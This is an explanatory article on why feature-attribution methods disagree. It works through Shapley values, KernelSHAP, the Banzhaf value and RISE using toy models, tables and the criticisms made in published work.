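# Why feature-attribution methods disagree: Shapley values, RISE, Sobol indices and HSIC compared

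## Features, masks and importance scores

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by giving each part of the input, called a feature, a numerical score for how much it mattered. In a loan application, the features are the columns of a table (salary, credit score, past bankruptcies). In a film review they are words, and in a photograph they are usually patches of the image, with the scores drawn over the picture as a heatmap. Engineers use these scores to find out what a model relies on. For example, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, describe an image classifier that detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The scores for "cow" were highest over the one black sheep, and the researchers suspect that the training photographs contained few black sheep.

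Two attribution methods, applied to the same prediction of the same model, often rank different features as the most important. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods. One often checks whether salary counts for more than credit score in a loan approval, and considers two methods to disagree if one ranks salary higher and the other ranks credit score higher. Another had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in a second. Differences in the raw scores bothered them much less, since 24 of the 25 thought that different methods use different scales and their scores are therefore not directly comparable. They wanted the methods to agree on the top features, their order and their signs.

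Two attribution methods can disagree without either being faulty, though sometimes one is. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements to mathematical choices that users rarely see, such as what replaces an absent feature, and argue that every attribution method makes assumptions. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) also counts it as disagreement when a single method gives different results under different settings. Two methods can also agree and both misdescribe the model, as *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research.

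### Hiding part of an input

A black-box model is one that an investigator can run but cannot look inside. Such models are common. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of companies that use other firms' neural networks over the web and never see their internal workings. Without that access, investigators cannot use methods that follow gradients through the network, so they have to change the input, run the model again and compare the outputs.

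The usual change is to hide some features and keep the rest. A mask records which features are hidden as a list M_1, M_2, ..., M_d, with one entry for each of the d features, where M_i = 1 means that feature i is visible and M_i = 0 means that it is hidden. Each mask picks out a set S of visible features, and there are 2^d possible masks. A photograph cut into a 7 by 7 grid of patches has 49 features and about 563 trillion masks. One reason to use patches is that treating each pixel as a feature would give far more masks. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) gives another reason, which is that changes to single pixels bring out only low-level detail. Some methods also allow values between 0 and 1, which dim a patch without hiding it completely, but 0 and 1 are enough to define everything that follows.

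Hiding a feature is harder than it sounds. Most models need a value in every input slot and will not run on a table with an empty column, so something has to replace what the mask hides. The removal rule says what. Suppose that a bank's model uses salary and credit score, and that an investigator wants to hide one applicant's salary. There are three standard options:

- A fixed baseline puts in the same value every time, for instance zero or the average salary. For images the baseline is often black or grey.
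- A marginal rule draws the salary of some other applicant at random, pays no attention to the credit score, and averages the model's output over many such draws.
- A conditional rule also averages over draws, but only from salaries that occur together with this applicant's credit score.

The marginal and conditional rules give the same result if salary and credit score are statistically independent, but real features rarely are, so the two rules can produce different scores.

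Once the removal rule is fixed, every set S of features has a masked output v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are visible. For a model f, input x and baseline b, the first rule gives v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest), where the features in S keep their own values and the rest take the baseline's. The marginal rule gives E[f(x_S, X_rest)], with the hidden values drawn from their joint distribution. The conditional rule gives E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

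*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) requires a masked output to equal the model's ordinary prediction when every feature is visible, and not to depend on the values of hidden features. Blurring part of a photograph fails the second condition because it removes fine texture but leaves large shapes such as mountains recognisable, so the "hidden" region still affects the output. Training a new model for every set of features hides the missing features completely, but the masked outputs then come from models other than the one being explained.

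### When the effect of a feature depends on the others

The simplest thing to do with masked outputs is to subtract one from another. The marginal contribution of feature i to a set S that does not contain it is

v(S with i) − v(S),

the change in the output when i becomes visible and nothing else changes. (The word "marginal" has nothing to do with the marginal removal rule here; the two terms come from economics and from probability.) A feature has one marginal contribution for every set of the other features, 2^(d−1) in all. If these are all equal, the feature has a single effect and there is little to argue about.

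Usually they are not equal. Fel and colleagues give the example of a face: covering one eye, or only the mouth, may barely lower a classifier's output, while covering both at once lowers it a great deal. Removing one feature at a time would suggest that neither matters much. This is an interaction, a part of the output that depends on several features jointly and that no sum of separate effects can reproduce. For two features i and j it has an exact size, given a set S of other visible features:

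v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S).

The result is zero when the effect of adding both features equals the sum of their separate effects. It is positive when the pair adds more than that sum and negative when it adds less, for example when the two features carry the same information.

Interactions between features can reverse the sign of a feature's score. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, gave a sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The model rated it at about 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with about 0.54 when the words were hidden. Adding "but" while every other word was hidden lowered the rating. Averaged over the different sets of words it could join, however, its effect was positive, because "but" softens "bad" and points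 ahead to "enjoyable". Whether "but" made the review sound better therefore depends on which other words were visible when it was added.

### One prediction or many

The examples so far are local, meaning that each explains a single prediction, such as why a bank's model turned down one applicant. A global score describes the model over a whole distribution of inputs, and the bank could use it to see which columns its model relies on across all applicants. Local and global scores can differ widely. If a column for past bankruptcies decides a handful of cases and makes no difference to the rest, its local score is large for those few people, but its global score may be small.

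Global scores also start from masked outputs. Fumagalli and colleagues describe two ways to calculate them. One takes the variance of the masked output across all inputs in the distribution, which shows how much of the model's variation the visible features can produce. The other measures the model's average error with only those features visible, so it also requires the correct answers. Interactions complicate global scores just as they do local ones. In a model of California house prices, they found that median income had almost no effect on the variance by itself but a strong effect when they included its interactions, especially those with latitude and longitude.

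The definitions of local and global overlap, because a global measure can produce a local explanation. Sobol indices and HSIC came to attribution from global sensitivity analysis, a field that studies how uncertain inputs affect the output of a physical or mathematical model. Fel and colleagues adapted Sobol indices to explain single images, and Novello and colleagues did the same with HSIC. Both methods keep the image fixed and vary the masks at random, so the inputs whose influence they measure are the mask's switches.

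### Three choices behind a score

Covert and colleagues bring much of this variety into one scheme. They show that 26 methods, many of which their inventors had presented in quite different terms, all simulate the removal of features. They describe each method by three choices: how it removes features, what output it studies, and how it summarises the results.

After the removal rule, the second choice is which output to study. It can be the probability that the model assigns to a class, some function of that probability such as the log-odds, or the model's error. This choice can change the sign of a feature's score. Suppose the model predicted that a borrower would default, but the borrower repaid the loan. A column that raised the predicted risk of default gets a positive score if the output is that risk, but a negative score if the output is the model's accuracy, because the column made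 the prediction worse.

This comparison is mainly about the third choice, the summary. Occlusion, one of the oldest techniques for images, and RISE both set hidden pixels to zero and study the model's prediction, but they summarize it differently. Occlusion hides one region at a time and records the drop in the output, whereas RISE hides many regions at random and averages the outputs for which a given region stayed visible. Because the three choices are independent, researchers can also recombine them, and Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods this way. Their catalogue includes RISE and eleven entries based on the Shapley value. The versions of Sobol indices and HSIC that work on image masks appeared later, but with on-off masks they can also be described by a removal rule, an output, and a summary of how that output varies.

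An input with d features has 2^d masked outputs, which are too many to read and, for an ordinary photograph, too many to compute. Importance scores summarize them in d numbers, one per feature. In a model without interactions, this loses nothing, because the scores and the output with every feature hidden are enough to rebuild every masked output. With interactions, the summary generally loses information. Listing every interaction separately would keep all of it, but the list would have 2^d terms, as many as there are masked outputs. The designer of a score must therefore choose what to keep, and two scores that keep different information can rank the features differently even when both are calculated correctly.

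### A model with three patches

A very small model makes these decisions visible. It takes an image with three patches, A, B and C, and its output is

1.2A + C(2B − 1),

where each letter equals 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The output is a raw score for some class, say "zebra", and unlike a probability it can fall below zero. There are 2^3 = 8 masks:

| A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
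| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |

The last row is the prediction that needs explaining: with the whole image visible, the output is 2.2.

Patch A adds 1.2 to the output whatever else is visible, as a clear view of a zebra's head might. The effect of patch C depends on patch B. Suppose C contains black and white stripes and B shows what the stripes are on. C raises the output by 1 when B is visible, because the stripes then belong to an animal, and lowers it by 1 when B is hidden, because they could equally belong to a deckchair. B adds 2 when C is visible and nothing when C is hidden, because there are then no stripes to interpret. The interaction between B and C has size 2, and A does not interact with either patch.

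Patch C changes the output by one unit whenever it appears, raising it in half of the cases and lowering it in the other half. C could be called unimportant because these changes cancel on average, or important because it always changes the output. Both descriptions fit the table, which gives no reason to prefer either. A hidden patch always counts as 0 and all eight outputs are known exactly, so two measures can't differ here because of removal rules or sampling noise. If they also weight the masks the same way, any remaining difference comes from their definitions.

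The four families summarise such a table in different ways. The Shapley value gives each feature a share of the prediction, equal to its average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. The RISE score of a feature is the average output over random masks that leave it visible. Sobol indices treat the switches as random and measure the share of the output's variance due to each one, either alone or together with its interactions. HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, measures how strongly the output depends statistically on whether a feature is visible.

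## The Shapley value: a share of the prediction

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing what a group of players earns by cooperating. A game consists of a list of players and a function v that gives the amount each group could earn by itself. Masked outputs define a game whose players are features, so the same rule can divide up a prediction. The amount to divide is v(all) − v(none), the output with every feature visible minus the output with every feature hidden. In the three-patch model, this is 2.2 − 0 = 2.2.

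### An average over orders

Suppose that the patches appear one at a time, and that each receives the change in output at the moment it appears. These changes always add up to 2.2, but each patch's amount can depend on the order. Patch C gets −1 if it comes first and 1 if it comes after B. The Shapley value of feature i, written φ_i, averages over all d! possible orders:

φ_i = (1/d!) × Σ [v(P with i) − v(P)],

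where the sum runs over the orders and P is the set of features that come before i. Three patches have six orders:

| Order | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.2 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 1.2 | 2 | −1 |
| B, A, C | 1.2 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 1.2 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1.2 | 2 | −1 |
| C, B, A | 1.2 | 2 | −1 |
| Average | 1.2 | 1 | 0 |

The same marginal contribution turns up in several orders, because it depends only on which features are already visible and not on the sequence in which they appeared. The features in S, and no others, come before i in |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! of the orders. Collecting equal terms gives a weighted sum over sets:

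φ_i = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where S now runs over every set that does not contain i. For three patches the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single patch and 1/3 for the remaining pair. B adds 2 when C is visible, with or without A, and nothing otherwise, so its value is 2/6 + 2/3 = 1.

These weights give every size of set the same total say. In a photograph with 49 patches, a patch's contribution to the fully hidden image counts for as much as its contributions to all the sets of 24 other patches together, and there are about 32 trillion of those. (The Banzhaf value weights every set equally instead.)

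### Splitting the interactions

A third form of the Shapley value makes it easier to see what happened to patch C. Any table of masked outputs breaks up into pieces, one for each set of features. The piece m(S) is the part of the output that appears only when all the features in S are visible, after subtracting the pieces of every smaller set inside S. As Fumagalli and colleagues note, it is a standard result in game theory that the Shapley value divides each piece equally among its members:

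φ_i = Σ m(S)/|S|, summed over every set S that contains i.

Multiplying out the three-patch model gives 1.2A − C + 2BC. A's share is 1.2, from its own term. The joint term 2BC is split equally between B and C, so B's share is 1. C's share is 0, because its half of the joint term cancels the −1 from its own term.

C always changes the output, but it scores zero because a penalty and a bonus cancel. If the joint piece were 3 instead of 2, C would score 0.5. A zero Shapley value is poor evidence that a model ignores a feature, because it means only that the feature's contributions average to zero over the orders. Finding out whether the model uses C at all requires a different measure.

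### The four axioms

Averaging over orders may look like one reasonable compromise among many. The usual argument for it is that no other rule satisfies four conditions at once:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(all) − v(none).
- Symmetry: two features that make the same marginal contribution to every set of the others get the same score.
- Null player: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
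- Additivity: if one table of masked outputs is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two. A bank that adds the outputs of two risk models could add their scores for salary as well.

The proof starts with a game that has a single piece, m(S). Features outside S never change the output, so they get zero. The features in S are interchangeable, so they get equal scores, and efficiency fixes each score at m(S)/|S|. Every table of masked outputs is a sum of such games, so by additivity each feature's total score must be the sum of its scores in those games.

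By the theorem, the Shapley value is the only attribution that satisfies the four axioms for a given table of masked outputs. The theorem doesn't determine which table to use. Each removal rule defines its own v, and the resulting Shapley values satisfy all four axioms for that v. If v measures variance instead of a prediction, the same formula produces a global score, the Shapley effect. The theorem also doesn't show that a good explanation has to satisfy the axioms, and much of the criticism below is about whether it does.

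### KernelSHAP

The formula uses every masked output, so an exact calculation for an arbitrary model needs all 2^d of them. Under a marginal removal rule, each one is itself an average over many runs of the model. Practical tools therefore estimate Shapley values. The best known is SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced it along with KernelSHAP, an estimation method for black-box models.

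KernelSHAP turns the averaging problem into a regression, the fitting of a simple formula to data. The steps are:

1. Draw a sample of masks and record the masked output for each, using a marginal removal rule.
2. Give a mask with k visible features the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)], where C(d, k) is the number of masks with k visible features. The weight can decide how often a mask enters the sample or how much it counts in the fit, but applying it twice would distort the result.
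3. Fit the sum φ_0 + φ_1M_1 + ... + φ_dM_d to the recorded outputs, choosing the coefficients that make the weighted squared errors as small as possible.
4. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full mask, so make the fit exact there: φ_0 must equal v(none), and all the coefficients together must add up to v(all).
5. Read off φ_1 to φ_d as the scores.

With all 2^d masks in the regression, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. In the three-patch model, for example, the six masks with one or two visible patches all have weight 1/3, and the best fit is 1.2A + 1B + 0C. This formula matches four of the eight outputs and misses the other four by 1 each. For instance, it predicts 1 for B on its own, where the model outputs 0. No other additive formula that is exact when all patches are hidden and when all are visible fits better overall. The remaining errors come from the interaction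 between B and C.

The weights matter because, as *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) points out, the same regression with different weights gives other recognisable scores. The Shapley weights are largest for masks that hide nearly everything or nearly nothing. With 49 patches, the masks that show a single patch have about twelve times as much total weight as the masks that show 24.

A sample of masks gives only an estimate of the Shapley values. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) stresses that the derivation proves equality with the Shapley values only when every set is available, though in simulations far fewer samples came close. According to *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024), earlier work showed that the estimates converge on the Shapley values as the sample grows. The method saves model runs because each masked output helps to estimate all d scores at once. In Lundberg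 and Lee's tests on two decision trees, one that used all of its 10 features and one that used 3 of 100, the method needed fewer model runs to reach a given accuracy than one that samples marginal contributions separately for each feature.

Drawing more samples doesn't correct a poor removal rule. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with a conditional rule, but KernelSHAP uses a marginal one. Sarpong and Commey note that KernelSHAP's results depend on the marginal rule's assumptions about independence.

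### Is a fair division an explanation?

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, accept the mathematics but question its use. They argue that people who ask for an explanation usually want to know why one outcome occurred rather than another, how to get a better outcome, or whether the model's behaviour is acceptable. Shapley's rule, which divides a payoff and here divides the prediction, was not designed to answer any of these questions.

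Shapley values explain the difference between the prediction and v(none), but v(none) is often an average over all inputs, and there may be no input that produces it. A rejected applicant who asks why she was refused when others were accepted wants to be compared with those others, not with an average score. One remedy, which Kumar and colleagues credit to Merrick and Taly, is to choose the comparison cases deliberately, for example accepted applicants. This makes the contrast explicit, but it still doesn't tell the applicant what would happen if only her salary changed, because the Shapley value for salary averages that effect with other marginal contributions.

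Shapley values work less well as advice on what to change. Kumar and colleagues use a model with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the feature's Shapley value is 2. The output is highest at x = 1, but someone who wants a higher output might see this large positive score and raise x, which would lower the output. The score correctly measures the difference from the average, but it doesn't show how changing x would affect the output.

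They also object to averaging over every context, since people prefer some causes to others. Their example, from the philosopher Peter Lipton, is a beetle whose wings grow long at certain temperatures if it carries either of two mutations. Suppose a beetle has both. The temperature was necessary but neither mutation was, so people name the temperature as the cause. If the payoff is 1 for long wings and 0 otherwise, Shapley's rule gives the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6, which ranks the causes as Lipton would want but can't leave the mutations out.

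Lundberg and Lee did find some evidence in favor of Shapley values. They told 52 people a story about three men who score 5, 4 and 0 and together win the highest score in dollars, then asked them to assign credit for the $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. In a second task, 30 people assigned credit for a sickness score that was 5 with fever or cough alone but only 2 with both. Across the two tasks, people's answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with two rival methods. This suggests that Shapley values are a natural way to divide credit. But both tasks asked people to divide it, so the result leaves open whether people want a division when they ask why a model refused a loan.

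I expect the objection to matter most when users don't understand SHAP's output. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood it and still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment.

### Does additivity belong among the axioms?

The uniqueness theorem needs all of its axioms. Kumar and colleagues show that without additivity, other rules also satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the null player condition. One such rule gives nothing to features that have no effect and splits the prediction equally among the others. In the three-patch model every patch has some effect, so each would get about 0.73, which is an absurd account of the model. Additivity is needed to exclude such rules, but Kumar and colleagues find little reason for it. The sum of two games has no obvious meaning for someone who wants one prediction explained, and they quote the game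 theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call the axiom "mathematically convenient".

Lundberg and Lee had offered a way around this three years earlier. Drawing on a 1985 theorem by the economist Peyton Young, they derive the Shapley value without additivity, using a condition called consistency. It says that if a model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution to every set rises or stays the same, the feature's score must not fall. This is much easier to defend as a requirement on explanations than additivity. It also rules out the equal split. If the effect of patch A rises from 1.2 to 3, the equal shares of B and C rise from 0.73 to 1.33, although their marginal contributions have not changed. Consistency applied in both directions requires their scores to stay the same.

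So uniqueness holds without additivity. But Kumar and colleagues also object that Shapley values give little information about models that aren't sums of separate effects. Their example is a model that multiplies together independent features, each with an average of zero. If two features have the values 10 and 0.5, the output is 5. Hiding either one replaces it with its average of zero, so the output is 0 whenever a feature is hidden. Each feature therefore gets a Shapley value of 2.5, even though one feature's value is twenty times the other's.

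I don't think averaging over orders causes the equal scores. The masked outputs are the same for both features, so any summary that treats features alike would also give them equal scores. If a fixed baseline of 1 replaces the hidden features instead, the four outputs become 1, 10, 0.5 and 5, and the Shapley values become 6.75 and −2.75. The original removal rule lost the information about the two values when it produced the table, before any averaging.

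### Logically irrelevant features

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva make a different criticism of Shapley values, based on logic. A set of features guarantees a prediction if holding those features at their present values keeps the output the same whatever values the others take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee, and irrelevant otherwise. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports models in which irrelevant features have nonzero Shapley values, relevant features have Shapley values of zero, or both.

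A model with two on-off features is enough to show it. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use a small regression tree with these outputs:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The prediction to explain is the first row. The output is 1 whenever feature 1 equals 1, so feature 2 is irrelevant here. To compute the Shapley values, we hide a feature by averaging the output over its two values. The output is 0.75 with both features hidden, 1 with only feature 1 visible, 1.25 with only feature 2 visible, and 1 with both visible. Feature 1 adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, which averages to zero even though feature 1 determines the prediction. Feature 2 adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it receives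 the entire attribution of 0.25 despite being irrelevant.

A classifier with three features, also in the 2026 paper, behaves the same way: the only relevant feature scores 0 and the other two about 0.08 and −0.5. These are exact values, so sampling noise can't explain them. The evidence extends beyond a few toy models. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports a large number of counterexamples, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in boolean functions with any number of variables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which the feature with the largest absolute Shapley value is irrelevant. Létoffé and colleagues show the problem in a continuous model, so it isn't limited to models whose outputs jump.

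The arithmetic is correct, but the argument also assumes that an importance score should be zero for all irrelevant features and only for those. Whether that is right depends on the question. If someone wants to know whether changing feature 2 could alter this prediction, the answer is no, and a score of 0.25 would mislead them. But explaining how the output got from an average of 0.75 to 1 involves contexts in which feature 1 is still unknown, and there feature 2 makes a difference. Feature 1 scores zero because its contributions cancel, as they do for patch C.

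Logical relevance also has a drawback, since a tiny change in an output can make a feature relevant or irrelevant. If the third output in the table changes from 1.5 to exactly 1, feature 2 also guarantees the prediction and becomes relevant. At 1.0001 it is irrelevant again. For numerical outputs, Létoffé and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance within which two outputs count as the same, but this only moves the jump to another place.

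The critics have changed their position since 2023. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, argue that the fault lies in the choice of v, not in Shapley's rule. *The Explanation Game* (2025) and the 2026 paper keep the rule but replace the averaged output with a function v(S) that is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature model, this gives feature 1 a score of 1 and feature 2 a score of 0. The new scores are zero for exactly the irrelevant features, and they work for classes with no numerical order.

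To see how much the change matters in practice, Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with their own program, nuSHAP, on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, using the same samples of the models' behaviour for both programs. They scored the agreement between the two programs' feature rankings from 0 to 1, with most weight on the top five features. The mean score was 0 for the digits and 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers, and most of the others were below 0.5. They write that there is "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for the iris data, although some of that agreement is inevitable because there are only four features to rank. They also want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. That would be justified for conclusions that treat a SHAP score as a sign of logical relevance, but we can't tell from the rankings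 alone which publications do so.

The corrected scores also discard the different sizes of the patches' effects. In the three-patch model, if we treat each patch's visibility as its value, only all three patches together guarantee an output of exactly 2.2, so A, B and C get 1/3 each. With a tolerance of 1, A and B are enough without C, so they get 1/2 each and C gets zero again.

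## RISE: the average output when a feature is visible

RISE involves no orders and no subtraction, only an average of the outputs for random masks. For feature i, Petsiuk and colleagues define the score as

R_i = E[v(S) | M_i = 1],

where S is the set of features that a random mask leaves visible. If a patch matters to the class "goldfish", the output for "goldfish" should tend to be high when the patch is in view.

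Suppose each patch in the three-patch model is visible with probability 1/2, so that all eight masks are equally likely. Patch A is visible in four of them, with outputs of 1.2, 1.2, 0.2 and 2.2, so its score is their average, 1.2. The same calculation gives 1.1 for B and 0.6 for C. C's score equals the model's average output over all eight masks.

### How RISE makes its masks

RISE gives every pixel a score but doesn't switch pixels on and off one by one. That would mean too many masks, and Petsiuk and colleagues add that scattered changes to single pixels can swing a classifier's output for no good reason. They therefore draw the masks on a coarse grid and enlarge them. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the steps are:

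1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 1 with probability p, otherwise to 0, independently of the rest.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between cell centres with intermediate values. The mask now fades smoothly from 1 to 0 and has no sharp edges that the classifier could mistake for an object.
3. Cut out a window of 224 by 224 pixels at a random position, so that the cell borders fall in a different place each time.
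4. Multiply the image by the mask, pixel by pixel, run the model and record its output for the class in question.
5. Repeat for N masks. Multiply each mask by the output it produced, add up the results, and divide by N × p.

Step 5 produces the whole heatmap at once, because every mask contributes to the score of every pixel it leaves visible. Petsiuk and colleagues set p to 1/2 and used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, numbers they chose by trial. RISE can also explain outputs other than class probabilities. For an image-captioning model, they recorded the probability of a single word, such as "horse", given the words before it.

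Multiplying a pixel by zero replaces it with a fixed baseline colour, which depends on whether the software applies the mask before or after preprocessing. Many networks first subtract an average colour from the image. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that masking after such preprocessing is equivalent to filling hidden regions from the constant image that the preprocessing turns into zeros, which in this case is the average colour. Masking the raw image would make those regions black.

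### Two kinds of conditional expectation

The formula for R_i and the conditional removal rule, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], are both conditional expectations, but they condition on different things. RISE conditions on a switch that the investigator sets by a coin toss. In the bank's model, knowing that the salary switch is on doesn't change the probability that the credit-score switch is on, however closely salaries and credit scores are related among real applicants. The conditional removal rule conditions on a value in the data, so knowing that an applicant has a high salary does change which credit scores are likely.

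The removal rule and the summary are separate choices, so one could combine the RISE average with a conditional removal rule, just as conditional Shapley values combine that rule with an average over feature orderings. Standard RISE needs no data other than the image.

### From RISE to the Banzhaf value

R_i is an average level of output, whereas the Shapley value is an average change. A short derivation connects the two kinds of score. Let Δ_i be the mean output when feature i is visible minus the mean output when it is hidden. The overall mean combines the two cases in proportion to how often they occur:

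E[v(S)] = p × R_i + (1 − p) × (R_i − Δ_i) = R_i − (1 − p) × Δ_i.

Rearranging gives

R_i = E[v(S)] + (1 − p) × Δ_i.

The first term and the factor 1 − p are the same for every feature, so ranking features by RISE score gives the same order as ranking them by Δ_i.

If the switches are independent, Δ_i is also an average marginal contribution. The other features then have the same chances of being visible whether i is on or off, so the comparison changes nothing but i. At p = 1/2, every set of the other features is equally likely, and Δ_i becomes

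β_i = (1/2^(d−1)) × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)], summed over every set S that does not contain i.

This is the Banzhaf value. It generalises a measure of voting power that John Banzhaf proposed in the 1960s, which counts how often a voter's support would change the outcome. In the three-patch model, adding B to each of the four sets of other patches raises the output by 0, 0, 2 and 2, so its Banzhaf value is the average, 1. A's is 1.2 and C's is 0. Adding half of each value to the mean output of 0.6 gives the RISE scores, which are 1.2 for A, 1.1 for B and 0.6 for C.

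Covert and colleagues noticed this connection, although RISE was not derived from the Banzhaf value. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) compares the weights. When p = 1/2, both methods give each output with feature i visible a weight of 1/2^(d−1). For outputs with i hidden, the Banzhaf value uses a weight of −1/2^(d−1) and RISE uses zero.

### Banzhaf and Shapley values

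The three patches have the same Banzhaf and Shapley values because their interactions are small. The joint piece m(S) adds to feature i's marginal contribution only when all the other members of S are visible. With fair coin tosses this happens with probability 1/2^(|S|−1), so each member's Banzhaf share is m(S)/2^(|S|−1), while its Shapley share is m(S)/|S|. The two shares are equal for single features and pairs. For an interaction among three features they are 1/4 and 1/3 of m(S), and for one among ten features they are 1/512 and 1/10. The Banzhaf value therefore gives much less weight than the Shapley value to effects that need many features at once, so the two can rank features differently.

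Because of the missing shares, Banzhaf values need not add up to v(all) − v(none). If the output is 1 when three patches are all visible and 0 otherwise, each patch gets 1/4, so the values add up to 3/4 instead of 1. The Banzhaf value satisfies the three Shapley axioms other than efficiency, and replaces efficiency with the rule that when two features are merged into one, the new feature's value equals the sum of their old ones. Merging two of the three patches, for example, gives a patch worth 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Shapley values break this rule, because the two patches get 1/3 each but the merged patch gets 1/2 instead of 2/3.

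Covert and colleagues acknowledge that which property matters more depends on the use, but they prefer the Shapley value because it divides the output completely. In *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) prefer the Banzhaf value. They find it easier to interpret, as the expected change in the prediction when a feature joins a random set of others, and see no reason to consider the order in which an applicant's sex and age appear. In their tests on models made of decision trees, the two values ranked features almost identically. Banzhaf values were faster to compute and less affected by rounding errors, which had caused different programs to rank the top ten features by Shapley value in different orders. The speed and accuracy results depend on the structure of trees, so they don't apply to an image classifier that RISE can only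 query.

Fitting a linear formula to the masked outputs also shows the relationship. KernelSHAP weights the masks unevenly and requires an exact fit when all features are visible and when all are hidden. With equal weights and no such requirement, the coefficients are the Banzhaf values, a result that Covert and colleagues credit to Hammer and Holzman. For the three-patch model, the best fit is −0.5 + 1.2A + 1B + 0C, which misses each of the eight outputs by 0.5. This fit is closer overall than KernelSHAP's, but it gives 1.7 for the actual prediction instead of 2.2.

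### The keep probability changes the ranking

The link to the ordinary Banzhaf value holds only at p = 1/2. At other settings some sets of visible features are more likely than others, and Δ_i becomes a weighted Banzhaf value. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) derives such values from a fit in which each mask's weight is its probability. The RISE scores for the three patches change considerably with p:

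| Keep probability | Mean output | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 1.12 | 0.22 | −0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.92 | 1.98 | 1.88 |

When p is small, a patch is usually visible almost alone. C then lowers the output, because B is rarely there to identify C's stripes. When p is large, the score mostly reflects the effect of removing one patch from a nearly complete image. B then matters most, because C's stripes lower the output when B is missing. B overtakes A once p exceeds 0.6. Averaging Δ_i evenly over every p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, because every set size then has equal weight.

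With 49 cells and p = 1/2, about 95% of masks leave between 18 and 31 cells visible. At its usual setting, RISE therefore measures how the model behaves on images that are roughly half hidden, and the average almost never includes the full image.

Software packages differ on this setting. Xplique, a library of explanation methods, keeps each cell with probability 0.5 by default, while Euranova's implementation of RISE defaults to a mask probability of 0.1. Two people who run RISE on the same classifier may therefore compute different quantities, and adding more masks would not reconcile their results.

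### An ignored patch does not score zero

Suppose the three-patch image had a fourth patch, D, that never affected the output. Its RISE score would be the mean output, 0.6, rather than zero, so RISE fails the null player axiom. It also fails efficiency, because the scores of A, B and C add up to 2.9 when there is only 2.2 to divide. If a classifier outputs 0.4 for every possible mask, RISE gives each of 49 patches a score of 0.4, for a total of 19.6, although the total to divide is zero.

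RISE satisfies symmetry and additivity if every feature has the same keep probability, but it does not satisfy consistency. If A's effect fell from 1.2 to 0, B's score would drop from 1.1 to 0.5 and C's from 0.6 to 0, even though their own marginal contributions had not changed. The change in the mean output shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking within one image, but it makes scores from different images hard to compare.

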